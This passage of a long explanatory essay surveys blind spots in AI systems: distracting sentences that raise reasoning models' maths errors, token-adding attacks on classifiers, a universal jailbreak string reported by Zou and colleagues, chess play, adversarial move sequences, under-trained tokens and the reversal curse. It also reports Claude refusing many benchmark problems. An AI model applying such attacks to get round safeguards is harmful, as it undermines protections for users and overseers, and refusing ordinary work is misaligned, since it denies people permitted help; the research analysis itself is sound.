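R1 got 1.5% of the problems wrong by chance, and 4.5% wrong when a wrong answer with any of the three triggers counted. For a smaller model trained on R1's answers, the combined figure was 8%, or 2.8 times its usual rate. The widely repeated claim that a sentence about cats triples a model's mistakes comes from these results.

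The evidence for that claim is thin. On 225 problems, 1.5% is about three errors and 4.5% is about ten. The combined figure also counts a problem as failed if R1 gets it wrong on any of three attempts. If R1 erred independently on 1.5% of attempts and the triggers had no effect, it would fail at least once on 4.4% of problems. Real errors cluster on the hard problems, so chance would add less than that, but Rajeev and colleagues do not explain whether their baseline also allowed several attempts.

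The results for single triggers are more informative. Each trigger multiplied R1's error rate by 1.0 to 2.0 and the smaller model's by 1.2 to 1.9. According to the paper's abstract, the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but none of the three triggers did that to either model. R1 still solved more than 95% of the problems.

A later version of the study seems to have found a larger effect. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's*, a summary of the conference paper, the triggers made some models up to 700% more likely to give a wrong answer on a set of 1,000 problems. Telling the models to ignore unrelated statements helped but did not solve the problem. Extra training made some models more resistant, but they still failed on triggers not used in that training.

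### Longer answers

The triggers also made reasoning models write more. The table shows how often the answer to a problem was much longer with a trigger than without one.

| Model | More than 1.5 times as long | More than twice as long | More than four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Smaller model trained on R1's answers | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
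| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

A reasoning model's answers vary in length from one attempt to the next, so some of these increases would have happened without a trigger. Rajeev and colleagues do not show how many.

One of their examples suggests how a trigger can do harm. Asked for the length of one side of a triangle, R1 used 2,346 tokens and correctly answered 61. With the question about 175 added, it used 16,420 tokens. It made a mistake listing the possible lengths, found that its result contradicted a theorem, and settled on 175 because the problem had suggested it. Hints in mathematics questions are usually helpful, so a model that has read many such questions has some reason to rely on them. R1's broad training may therefore have contributed to the mistake.

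This also casts doubt on whether the trigger exposes a blind spot that people do not share. Rajeev and colleagues say that people ignore the triggers when told to solve the problem, but they report no test of this, and a suggested answer might well sway a student.

### Distractions in 2026

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested eight models newer than R1 and o1 on problems from a well-known American mathematics competition, after altering the text in 13 fixed ways. The best commercial models mostly handled the alterations, except that Claude refused to answer many of the problems. Models with publicly available weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and all of it on some alterations. Their failures included misreading the altered text and losing track of their own reasoning.

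This is encouraging for the best models, but every model faced the same 13 prepared alterations. A model that copes with those might still fail on one designed specifically for it.

Even a fixed distraction can lower a language model's accuracy. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam and tested 38 models. Models that reason at length by default were more accurate overall, but they lost as much accuracy to the red herring as models that cannot reason this way. This counts against the idea that extra reasoning protects a language model. Extra search likewise gave KataGo only limited protection.

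In *ArithmAttack*, Ul Abedin, Qamar and colleagues (2025) inserted extra punctuation marks throughout arithmetic problems without changing any words. All eight models they tested were less accurate on the altered problems, and adding more punctuation lowered accuracy further.

One proposed remedy is a form of self-play, which is the cause of KataGo's weakness according to proposition (a). *Seirênes* (2026) trains models to reason amid distractions that evolve during training. This is closer to the contest between KataGo and its adversary than to ordinary self-play, because one side tries to cause mistakes.

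### Does a larger model resist better?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, extended FAR.AI's experiments on model size. They used two families of pretrained models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). As in the earlier experiments, most of the tasks were to classify a message, and the attacks added a few tokens to it. They counted only messages that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that errors it made without an attack would not count as a lack of robustness.

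Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one Pythia model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth its size. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed.

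Adversarial training, which adds examples of an attack to the training data, worked much more reliably. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary messages. After five rounds, the attacks' success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach that rate, but more computing.

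Howe and colleagues trained the models on attacks at the end of a message, then moved the attack to test whether the models had learned only to ignore a suspicious ending. When the attack came 90% of the way through the message, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably. So larger models generalise better from the attacks they were trained on, but only to a limited extent. KataGo's defence also generalised poorly to a new kind of ring.

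At each model size, doubling both sides' computing helped the attacker more than the defender. But larger models with adversarial training took more computing to attack from the start. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computing than defending it. This is a cautious reason for optimism about large models, though it depends on adversarial training and not on pretraining alone.

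*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that larger models are not always harder to fool. It tested attacks on three models that rate chatbot answers, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and one kind of attack worked better the larger the model was.

Like FAR.AI's earlier experiments, these studies vary size but not breadth. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, about 60 times as many as Pythia, but the two families differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the data.

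### Image models under attack

CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, would be a natural test of whether broad pretraining helps, since its advantage over narrower models on unfamiliar pictures is well established. The evidence that it also resists deliberate attack better is much weaker. Its known failures, such as being misled by words written on an object, do not show whether a narrower classifier of equal accuracy would be easier or harder to fool.

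*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models of many sizes and kinds. Attacks succeeded nearly 50% of the time against small models and less than 15% of the time against the largest, and each tenfold increase in size lowered the rate by about 13 percentage points. Training method seemed to matter little. But the attacks were random noise, masks, pasted objects and existing sets of distorted or redrawn pictures. They did not use a model's responses to find its weak points, so the result is better evidence of how models handle messy images than of how they withstand an intelligent attacker.

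Howe and colleagues cite studies, including the one by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, in which more pretraining data or larger networks made image models more resistant to deliberate attacks. They also cite later work concluding that scale alone would not solve the problem. This evidence gives some support to the idea that more data makes attacks harder, but not specifically to the idea that captions or varied subjects do.

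### How much these failures prove

Broad pretraining does not remove blind spots. A pretrained model can classify nearly all ordinary spam correctly and still fail on most messages once an attacker adds a few tokens. Rajeev and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues, which found that a single added string worked across many requests and several safety-trained models.

A defender of broad data can reply that these attacks exploit the narrow training that comes last, not the broad pretraining. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of its training, with far less data than they used for pretraining, so an attack that breaks those refusals may reveal a weakness only in the safety training. The same reply applies to Howe's classifiers, which learned each task from 20,000 examples.

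A weak safety layer cannot explain why a stray remark leads a model to a wrong answer on a mathematics problem, because nobody trains a model to refuse a question about the side of a triangle. The model is also generally good at mathematics. A weak safety layer cannot explain the forecasting contradictions either, since those questions were ordinary and had nothing to do with safety.

But the defender can blame a different late stage of training. R1 was trained further in reasoning, and both R1 and V3 were trained to respond to users, which may have taught them to take every remark in a question seriously. Reasoning training is not the whole cause, because V3 was not trained in long reasoning as R1 was, and the search still fooled it on 35% of the problems it could otherwise solve. Ruling out the other late training would require attacking a model straight after pretraining, on a task it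 can already do.

The effect of the maths triggers is also milder than a true blind spot, which makes a system consistently wrong. R1 still answered more than 95% of problems with a trigger correctly. The triggers show that irrelevant text can affect a broadly trained model, but not that it causes anything as severe as KataGo's failure with rings.

None of this refutes the weaker claim that breadth leaves fewer blind spots or makes them harder to find. Testing that claim requires attacks of comparable effort, and these differed greatly. The search for maths triggers needed at most about 32,000 answers from V3 (20 for each of 1,618 problems), plus the work of the two helper models. KataGo's adversary played about a million games and used 2,200 processor-days. The smaller search caused a small rise in errors and the larger one caused a collapse, so the two results cannot show which system is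 harder to break. A larger search for maths triggers might find much worse ones, or it might find few further weaknesses in R1.

The tasks also differ. A model that gets a maths problem wrong fails only that problem, while KataGo loses the whole game when it makes a mistake about a ring. Fluri and colleagues used one method on both kinds of system but could not compare the failure rates, because one system was judging chess positions and the other was predicting elections and sports records. Testing both on the same game would remove that difference, though the engine would still be much the stronger player.

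## How language models play chess

Chess is a good test of proposition (b), that broad human data would leave fewer blind spots. Its written record includes rules, textbooks, commentary and millions of games, so a language model should know chess much better than Go. If reading about a game is enough to make a program play it soundly, the effect should appear in chess.

### A text predictor that played at club level

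For most of 2023, chatbots were known for playing terrible chess. ChatGPT confidently made illegal moves, and people posted funny videos of its games. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a forum post, argued that it could play at about 1000 Elo with the right prompts. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points, and strong club players are rated around 1800 to 2000.

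On 18 September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. Grant Slatton (2023), who had failed to build a decent chess bot on GPT-4, reported the same day that the new model played at about 1800 Elo. It beat the engine Stockfish at a setting he rated 1700, lost respectably at a setting he rated 2000, and never attempted an illegal move.

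Chess players record games in a standard notation, with a header that names the players and then a numbered list of moves. In *Playing chess with large language models*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2023) gave a language model such a record, with two of the best players in history in the header, and had it predict the next move. He then added the opponent's reply and had the model predict again.

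The model played at least a few thousand moves without making an illegal one. This is difficult because the game record lists only moves, so the model has to work out where every piece stands and whether a move would expose its own king. It beat Carlini, a casual player. GPT-4, which was stronger in most other respects, could not finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves.

The model was still predicting text rather than choosing the moves most likely to win. When Carlini opened with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model brought out its own king too. This is one of the worst possible replies, but people often play it because the game is a joke by then. The model had learned from broad human data what people play in that position, even when it is a bad move.

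### Why the chat models played worse

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight tested a range of language models against Stockfish on a low setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that most played as badly as expected, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played surprisingly well. People have proposed three causes for the difference: the games in the training data, the form of the prompt, and the later tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

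Simon Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, points to a paper in which OpenAI said that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in standard notation, all between players rated 1800 or higher. That might explain why no other company's model had shown any skill at chess by then. But GPT-4 was trained on those games and still played badly in conversation, so good data alone cannot be enough.

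Dynomight's second round of tests suggested that much of the ability was there but hard to bring out. Willison reports that two changes to the prompt helped GPT-4o most: including three examples of a position and a valid reply, and having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing its own. Repeating the moves may help it work out the current position. With these changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

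This complicates the case for (b). A model can learn something from broad data but fail to use it because of how the question is phrased, and for the user the result is the same as if the model had never learned it.

### Reasoning models since 2025

In 2024, Saplin, an independent researcher, had language models play 30 games each against an opponent that picked its legal moves at random. The models could ask to see the board and a list of legal moves, but none of them won a game. Stockfish wins every game against the same opponent, in 32 moves on average.

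*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) extended this test to more than 50 models. A model loses if it replies three times in a row without a valid action, or takes ten turns without making a move. A model scores 50% if it wins as often as it loses, so one that draws every game also scores 50%. The table shows how the games ended, on average, for models with and without training in long reasoning.

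| How the game ended | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkmated the random player | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Model lost by failing to follow instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Random player checkmated the model | 0% | 2.8% |

Reasoning helped a great deal, but not equally for all models. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at its medium setting. DeepSeek R1, which solved more than 95% of the maths problems in the study of distracting remarks, lost 60% of its games here because it failed to follow instructions.

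Kolasani and colleagues then matched the best models against an engine with adjustable strength. The strongest, o3 at its low setting, reached a rating of about 758, slightly above the average player on chess.com. According to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard, the reasoning models of 2025 "nailed both instruction following and chess skill". That seems generous for a rating of 758, though the models had clearly improved since 2024.

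The results also depended on details that should not matter. Without the list of legal moves, xAI's Grok 3 Mini scored 36.7% against the random player instead of 61.7%, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 86.7% instead of 73.3%. Writing the board as a single line of text instead of a diagram raised o4-mini's score to 95% and barely changed Grok 3 Mini's. Each setting had only 30 games, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

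In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, opened its Game Arena with a three-day chess tournament between leading language models. The Spectator called the play "woeful", but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than in disqualification for illegal moves. Almost every game began with the Sicilian Defence, presumably because people write about it so much. The arena later added poker and the party game Werewolf. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all the rankings. These rankings compare language models only with one another, so they don't measure how well the winner plays chess.

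### How far they are from engines

Language models do best at chess puzzles. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 scored between 68% and 100%, depending on the type of tactic, and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 68% and 92%. The chat version of GPT-5, which reasons less, scored between 28% and 68%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 8% and 56%.

Language models do worse on new puzzles. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* consists of 100 positions that a program generated by having Stockfish play games after six random opening moves. Each position has a single best move, and none had appeared anywhere else. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40%. The puzzle labels in the other paper match those of a public collection on Lichess, a free chess server, so models may have been trained on some of those puzzles.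 But Epoch also filtered out the easiest positions, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

People also found Epoch's puzzles hard. Five players each tried 20 of them. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, while a player rated 2265 solved 50% and one rated 1700 solved 47%. With so few puzzles per person, the test distinguishes poorly between players of different strength, and a score near 40% does not show that a model plays at club level.

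A full game is less forgiving than a puzzle because a player makes dozens of decisions and one blunder can lose. *ChessBench* (July 2026) describes the newest models' results as "novice-level" and attributes them to the models' failure to keep track of the board. Its main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The paper calls for caution because its listed author is Claude itself. Its explanation also seems incomplete, since failing to track the board doesn't account for the 27% of moves that were illegal even with the list.

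Some programs presented as chess language models are much stronger because they contain an engine. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) describes Queen, which a Princeton group released in October. Queen combines a small language model with a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network reads the board, and the language model turns its output into a move and an explanation. Queen is rated 2697, but the network alone is rated 2987, and the language model without the network is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

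That last figure is weak evidence of what a language model could learn by itself, because this one had learned to rely on the network. It does show that the chess skill came from the engine. A player rated 800 points below an opponent scores about one point in 100 games. The gap between o3's 758 and the network's 2987 is nearly three times as large, although the two ratings come from different scales.

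These results are some evidence against the idea that reading about a game is enough to play it well. They are much weaker evidence about blind spots, because a model that plays like a casual amateur blunders in all kinds of positions.

### The same rules on unfamiliar boards

A language model can do well in famous positions by remembering good replies, without applying the rules of chess. On a board nobody has seen, it can't recall an exact match. The rules are the same on every board, so if a model makes more illegal moves as positions become less familiar, it was probably relying at least partly on memory. A drop in the quality of its moves is harder to interpret, because strange positions may be harder to play and even a weak player can know the rules.

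*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tests this idea by changing the rules slightly. The researchers asked models whether the moves in a short opening were legal, first in standard chess and then in a version where knights and bishops swap starting squares. For example, the opening 1. e4 e6 2. Be2 Bc5 is legal in standard chess because both bishops move along diagonals, but knights starting on those squares could not make the same moves. Knowing how the pieces move should be enough to answer correctly in both versions, whereas memorised openings help only in the first. The researchers also asked where the bishops start in the altered game, to check that the models had understood the change. Across the paper's tasks, models generally did worse when the rules changed.

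A larger test from 2026 kept the rules and changed the boards. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, made three sets of 500 positions:

- familiar positions, which had each come up at least 1,000 times in a database of master games;
- nearby positions, which arose after ten random moves by each side and were not in the database;
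- unfamiliar positions, with both kings and up to ten random pieces per side scattered over the board.

Each model was asked for the best move, and its answer was scored by how much worse it was than Stockfish's choice, in hundredths of a pawn. The maximum loss was ten pawns, which was also the penalty for an illegal move. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, as well as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 with as little reasoning as possible.

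Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar. On the scattered boards, models that did little or no reasoning played no better than a program choosing legal moves at random, and their illegal moves rose sharply. Each new generation of GPT improved, but least on unfamiliar boards. Pleiss and colleagues treat the illegal moves as their best evidence that the models had not learned to apply the rules in every position.

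That evidence is good but has a likely confound. The researchers made sure that the player who had just moved was not in check, but the player to move could be, which makes most moves illegal. Scattered pieces probably produce such checks more often than ordinary openings do, so a model could make more illegal moves on those boards even if it applied the rules equally well everywhere. A human beginner would also make more mistakes there, though probably not on most moves.

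Lichess' *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*, a blog post on three studies of this kind, gives figures from an early version of the paper. Without reasoning, ChatGPT's models found a legal move on only about one in four unfamiliar boards. With a moderate amount of reasoning, GPT-5 almost never moved illegally, but its moves on those boards still lost an average of 2.99 pawns, about the value of a knight. So GPT-5 knew the rules but had to reason step by step to apply them, and knowing them did not make it good at planning.

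The same post describes a study that rotated boards by 90 degrees, much as Fluri and colleagues did with Leela. The rotation changed ChatGPT's evaluation by about 25 pawns on average. A few positions that it scored as forced wins may have inflated that average, and the researchers had not turned on its longer reasoning. In another study in the post, GPT-5 with reasoning answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but correctly judged who was ahead only two times out of five.

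### Networks trained only on chess

Specialised networks move legally in unusual positions much more reliably than general language models do. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer on about 528 million positions, labelled with Stockfish's preferred moves. The network saw no general text and did not search. They removed every training position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour, and tested the network on such positions.

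| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 white knights and four rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Chess960 is a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. Agreement with Stockfish is a poor measure there, because many opening moves are about equally good. But on the boards full of knights, the network made legal moves nine times in ten and showed almost no ability to pick good ones. It seems to have learned the rules well enough to apply them to boards unlike any in its training, but to have learned strategy that applies mainly to positions like those in its training games.

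Even a small rate of illegal moves adds up over a whole game. In full games, 99.92% of the network's moves were legal in ordinary chess, 99.36% in Chess960, and 95.96% in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. If illegal moves occurred independently, the network would play at least one in about 3% of 40-move games in ordinary chess, 23% in Chess960, and 81% in Horde.

The evidence on playing strength in Chess960 is mixed. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a chess transformer with nine million parameters was rated 2054 in ordinary games on Lichess but 1539 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues' larger network was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960 on the same site. In their own tournament, however, it finished above Stockfish's second- and third-lowest settings in ordinary chess but below both in Chess960.

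Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people can't use their memorised openings in Chess960 either, so a network that can't use its own does not fall behind them. Stockfish searches for a good move in the same way in Chess960 as in standard chess, and it keeps its strength. The difference in opponents may also explain the large drop in the earlier study, whose network played Chess960 against other programs. Ratings against people can therefore miss a weakness that shows up against opponents without the same habits.

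The comparison with chatbots is some evidence against the idea that broad pretraining would prevent blind spots. A network that learned only from chess positions made legal moves on at least 90% of the strange boards, while ChatGPT's models without reasoning did so about a quarter of the time. The tests differed, and the boards full of knights were easier in one respect, since Black had only a king and White was never in check. Even so, the network seems to have learned the rules more reliably from hundreds of millions of examples of the task than the chatbots did from a broad collection of text that includes explanations of the rules. Reasoning closed most of that gap for GPT-5, which suggests that broadly trained models have learned the explanations but do not apply them reliably without reasoning.

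### Whether the model keeps a board in memory

A model that plays from a list of moves has to reconstruct the position. Adam Karvonen trained a small language model to predict the next character in recorded chess games, without giving it the rules. Yusuf reports in *Checking out models* that it learned to play at a rating of about 1300. Karvonen then used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal values, to find which piece stood on each square. The probes recovered the board, so the model's internal values contained the position.

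But a probe cannot show that the model uses this information to choose its moves. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, tested 24 chess models of about 86 million parameters each and found that in most of them, the board recovered by a probe had no causal role in predicting the next move. They had also trained half the models to report the board as well as predict moves, but those models still did not reliably make legal moves.

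Carlini had noticed a related problem in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. He took puzzles from real games and used a program to find a second, legal but very unlikely series of moves that led to the same position. Given the unlikely series, the model solved only half as many puzzles as it did with the original moves. An engine that looks only at the current position would treat both cases the same. Carlini suggests that the unlikely moves may have made the game look like one between weak players, so the model predicted weak moves, or that they may have disrupted its internal representation of the board.

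### Steering a model towards an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity then searched for such histories deliberately. They call a chess model sound if its preferred move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. To look for exceptions, they had an attacker play White against the model. On each turn, the attacker chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. The attacker won when the model made an illegal move.

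The table shows how often this happened to two models trained on random legal games. The second had 20 times as much training data.

| How White chose its moves | 500,000 training games | 10 million training games |
|---|---|---|
| The legal move the model itself rated most likely | 41.9% | 17.2% |
| A random legal move | 95.4% | 67.3% |
| The move most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 99.6% | 97.2% |

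Training on more data cut failures by more than half in games that followed the model's own expectations, and also reduced them against random moves, but it barely helped against an attacker that searched for mistakes. This is close to the fourth view's prediction that broad coverage helps ordinary users much more than it protects against attackers.

One attack chose moves to maximize the errors in the board state decoded by the probe. Against the model trained on 10 million games, it succeeded 54.1% of the time, less often than random moves did. Increasing the probe's errors apparently did little to produce illegal moves, which fits the finding that most of the models do not use the decoded board state.

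Human games were better training data for some purposes. A model trained on 16 million Lichess games made an illegal move in 10.7% of games against random moves, but in 28.7% when White played the moves the model ranked highest. None of the 24 models was sound, although the choice of data and training method greatly affected how often they failed.

The attack resembles the one on KataGo, since both attackers make only legal moves and consult a copy of the victim to choose them. But KataGo's adversary exposed one serious error in a player that beats every human. Balogh and Jelasity's models are small, play weakly and learned only from chess records, so their illegal moves show an incomplete grasp of the rules rather than a gap in otherwise strong play. A closer parallel to the Go attack would use the same kind of search against a network that is rated above 2000 and plays without search, with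 the attacker trying to win instead of provoking an illegal move.

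## Language-model errors that come from tokens, order and likely answers

Language models make most of their chess mistakes because they play weakly, so chess is a poor place to look for their blind spots. They also fail at tasks that look trivial, such as repeating a word, reversing a fact or counting a row of digits. Some of these failures seem to come from how a model takes in text, or from being trained to predict the next token. If so, more text of the same kind might not remove them, which would count against proposition (b), that broad human data would leave fewer blind spots.

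Most of the experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have replaced the models several times since, so the results are better evidence about why such errors arise than about how often current chatbots make them.

### Tokens that hardly occur in the training text

A language model can read and write only the tokens in its fixed vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported that GPT models could not repeat some of their own tokens. ChatGPT repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and "TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions responded to other tokens with excuses or insults.

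They had the GPT-3 model try to repeat all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, then gave ChatGPT the few thousand that had caused trouble, which narrowed the list to 374. About 241 of these were often fragments of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". The other 133 or so made the models stall or produce something unrelated.

The likely cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the network's vocabulary and the text used to train the network. Developers build the vocabulary first, with a separate program called a tokeniser. It usually starts with very short pieces of text and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together, so a username that fills thousands of lines can become a single token. If the developers then leave the source of that username out of the network's training text, the token hardly ever appears in training. Rumbelow and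 Watkins tentatively suggested this explanation because many of the strange tokens looked like Reddit usernames or scraps from online shops and game logs.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a way to detect under-trained tokens. A network stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In many models, training also pulls these numbers towards zero, so the embedding of a token that never appears shrinks to almost nothing. Land and Bartolo picked out the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious embeddings and prompted the model to repeat them. They counted a token as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1%.

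In OLMo, whose training data is public, the size of a token's embedding closely followed how often the token appeared in that data. The 2% shortlist contained 175 under-trained tokens, and a test of nearly the whole vocabulary found only 16 more. Every model tested had some under-trained tokens, typically 0.1% to 1% of its vocabulary.

The table shows how many they confirmed in five models, out of roughly 1,000 suspects each.

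| Model | Tokeniser | Under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Its own | 49 |
| GPT-J | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 |
| Phi-2 | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 103 |
| GPT-NeoX | Its own, built from the network's training text | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 | Borrowed from GPT-NeoX | 178 |

The models differ in other ways, but with both tokenisers the number was higher in the models that borrowed them.

Under-trained tokens are therefore a gap in coverage, the cause that proposition (a) gives for game engines' blind spots. They occur even in models trained on some of the broadest collections of text ever assembled, so overall breadth does not guarantee enough examples of every kind of input. More text from the same sources would not help much, because the missing strings come from sources that the developers left out. A single document can also create such tokens. In StarCoder2, a code model, several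 came from one file that repeated a long nonsense string to show how long a variable name can be.

This failure is fairly easy to repair. By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have fixed ChatGPT's behaviour. Changing the tokeniser also removes the old problem tokens, though it can introduce new ones. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many tokens from the older vocabulary, while GPT-4o's new tokeniser had under-trained tokens of its own, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. A few tokens that confused Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models.

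Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokeniser from text that resembles the training data and looking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. Developers can search thoroughly because even the largest vocabularies in the study had only about 256,000 entries, but nobody can make a similar list of every kind of fight around a ring in Go.

### Facts learned in one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often cannot do the same with facts they learn in training.

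The researchers invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and trained GPT-3 further on short sentences about them. The name always came before the description for 30 of the celebrities and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that the researchers paired names and descriptions at random to avoid conflicts with the pretraining text. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered new questions correctly.

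| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The model failed almost all of the reverse questions. When it had only seen the name before the description, giving it the description made the right name no more probable than a random one from the same set. A better prompt revealed GPT-4o's hidden chess ability, but here the model seemed to have no hidden ability to reveal.

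The training goal may explain this. A model trained on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" is penalized for predicting the title badly after the name, but the sentence doesn't require it to predict the name after the title. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training therefore attaches information about the title to the name and not the other way round, though they offer only a sketch of this explanation.

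The models did not lack the logic. GPT-4 could reverse a fact without trouble when the sentence was in its prompt.

Adding more data of the same kind did not help. The researchers increased the number of training sentences from about 3,000 to 40,000, tried models of different sizes, and repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama. They also added other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, hoping the model would learn that order does not matter. It still failed on the facts it had seen in only one order.

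Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of each parent it had named, it gave the right answer at least once in ten attempts for only 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI can check the order in which the names appeared in GPT-4's training data. The test also included only pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in one direction, which makes the gap look larger. The early Llama models, which had no chat tuning, also did much better at naming parents than children.

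Berglund and colleagues accept that broad data may hide the problem if the web states most important facts in both orders, but it will not do so for obscure facts. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say the failure remains even after training on trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few words or names are very common and most are rare.

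Suppose one mention in 20 puts the parent before the child. A film star's family with 1,000 mentions will appear in that order about 50 times, but a family with only five mentions has a 77% chance of never appearing in that order. A larger collection of text includes more mentions of that family, but also many new families with only a few mentions each.

Changing what the model has to predict works better. Golovneva and colleagues train a model on every passage both forwards and backwards, while keeping chosen parts such as names intact. This did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary training with the same amount of computing, and it also improved results on standard tasks when both methods used the same data. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns partly by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama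 scored 0%. The two models differ in many ways, but further training with a new method designed to avoid the problem also raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

This failure comes partly from coverage, since a fact that appears in both orders in the training data causes no trouble, and partly from the training goal, which makes the model learn each order separately. Web search should also help, because it puts a sentence stating the fact in the prompt, where models can reverse it.

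### Counting letters and repeated items

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the letters in words such as "strawberry", and tokens are at most part of the cause. People usually blame tokens because a word reaches the network as one or more tokens, not as letters. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked models to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% correctly and GPT-4 99.9%. These models could therefore recover the letters, but to count them without writing them down, they had to recall the spelling and count at the same time.

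Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, avoided the problem of spelling by using rows of ones and zeros. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 a long row of ones ending in a single zero and asked for the last digit. At about 300 digits, Gemini started to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. It also improved when they added a hint that the answer might not be 1, or replaced the ones with alternating ones and zeros.

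Their explanation concerns the network's design. A transformer predicts the next token from a list of numbers at the last position in the text. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from itself and the positions before it, so a single token matters less as the text grows longer.

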